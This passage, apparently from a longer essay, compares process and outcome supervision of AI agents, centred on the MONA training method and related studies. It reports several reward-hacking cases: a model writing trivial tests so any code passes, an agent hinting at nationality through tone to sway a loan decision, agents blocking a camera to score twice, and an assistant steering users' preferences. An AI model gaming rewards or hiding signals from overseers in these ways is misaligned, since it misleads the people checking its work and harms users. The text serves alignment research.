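Accuracy is only one reason to supervise steps. Some researchers value process supervision because a person approves each step on its merits, which gives the agent less reason to do things that people don't understand or want. Rollout labels also give feedback on every step, but they don't provide this benefit because they depend only on outcomes. Uesato and colleagues note that a person who scores intermediate steps may also defer to their outcomes instead of judging the steps themselves.

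Uesato and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction. The assistant could raise its score by steering users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. A rollout label would reflect the change, because the outcome includes the later satisfaction rating.

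In mathematics, supervising outcomes and supervising steps look more alike than they are. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were correct. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, because a wrong line of algebra usually leads to a wrong answer, while manipulating a user can lead to a high rating.

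Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method based on this distinction. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task.
3. The agent receives this approval, plus any immediate reward, for that step.
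4. Training passes no later rewards back to the step.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from a step that secretly sets up a false pass later. The overseer must not base approval on the step's observed consequences, and Farquhar and colleagues say this rules out automatic labels like those of *Math-Shepherd*.

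In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so almost any code passed. MONA training used the same rewards but didn't pass the reward for the code back to the test-writing step. The model trained this way had a lower measured score, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

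Another experiment tested a reward very similar to a rollout label. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. When the reward came from an ordinary judge's approval, the MONA agent did not use nationality. The researchers then replaced that approval with the result of a rollout, in which a frozen model read the rewritten application and made the decision. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. Training on one step at a time did not prevent this, because the reward still came from the outcome.

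Farquhar and colleagues rank six kinds of approval by how much safety they expect from each. The safest relies on the overseer predicting how they would finish the task themselves. Letting an AI finish the task in a simulator, which is roughly what rollouts from a restored website do, ranks fifth and loses most of the safety benefit. Playing the task out in the real environment ranks last and is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

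### What outcome labels can find that people miss

The main argument for rollout labels is that human approval is expensive and limited by what people understand. Rollouts can label millions of steps and reward a step that no reviewer would have approved. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would probably never find such a move, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems.

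Go is an unusually favorable case because its rules determine the winner without error. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. The audits show that most web and software tasks don't yet have such a measure. Their checks can also reject original solutions, which rollouts are supposed to reward. XLANG, the research group behind the OSWorld desktop benchmark, describes a task about changing the background in a code editor. The task's creators had marked it as impossible, but agents could do it by installing an extension. Rollouts scored by that check would have labeled installing the extension as a failure.

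Human approval has its own drawbacks. A MONA agent can still gain by making a single bad step look good, and a cautious overseer may teach it very little. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studied a small grid game in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the original results, agents cheated this way in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training. With MONA and an ideal overseer, they never cheated and did what was intended in 99.9% of runs. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a trained model, the best agent never cheated but did what was intended in only 11.9% of runs. Heath's very short training runs may explain much of that shortfall.

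Developers could also combine the two kinds of judgment. Lù and colleagues had their experts record harmful side effects separately from success, so an agent that bought the right product along with several unwanted ones would be marked as both succeeding and causing side effects. This was hard to automate with the models of the time. When a small GPT-4o judge reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

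Rollout labels could help people decide which steps to review. In the comment field example, someone checking the steps with unusually large advantages would quickly find the one that types in the description. But this review would miss unacceptable steps that barely change the chance of success, such as using another customer's discount code when the shades were already within budget.
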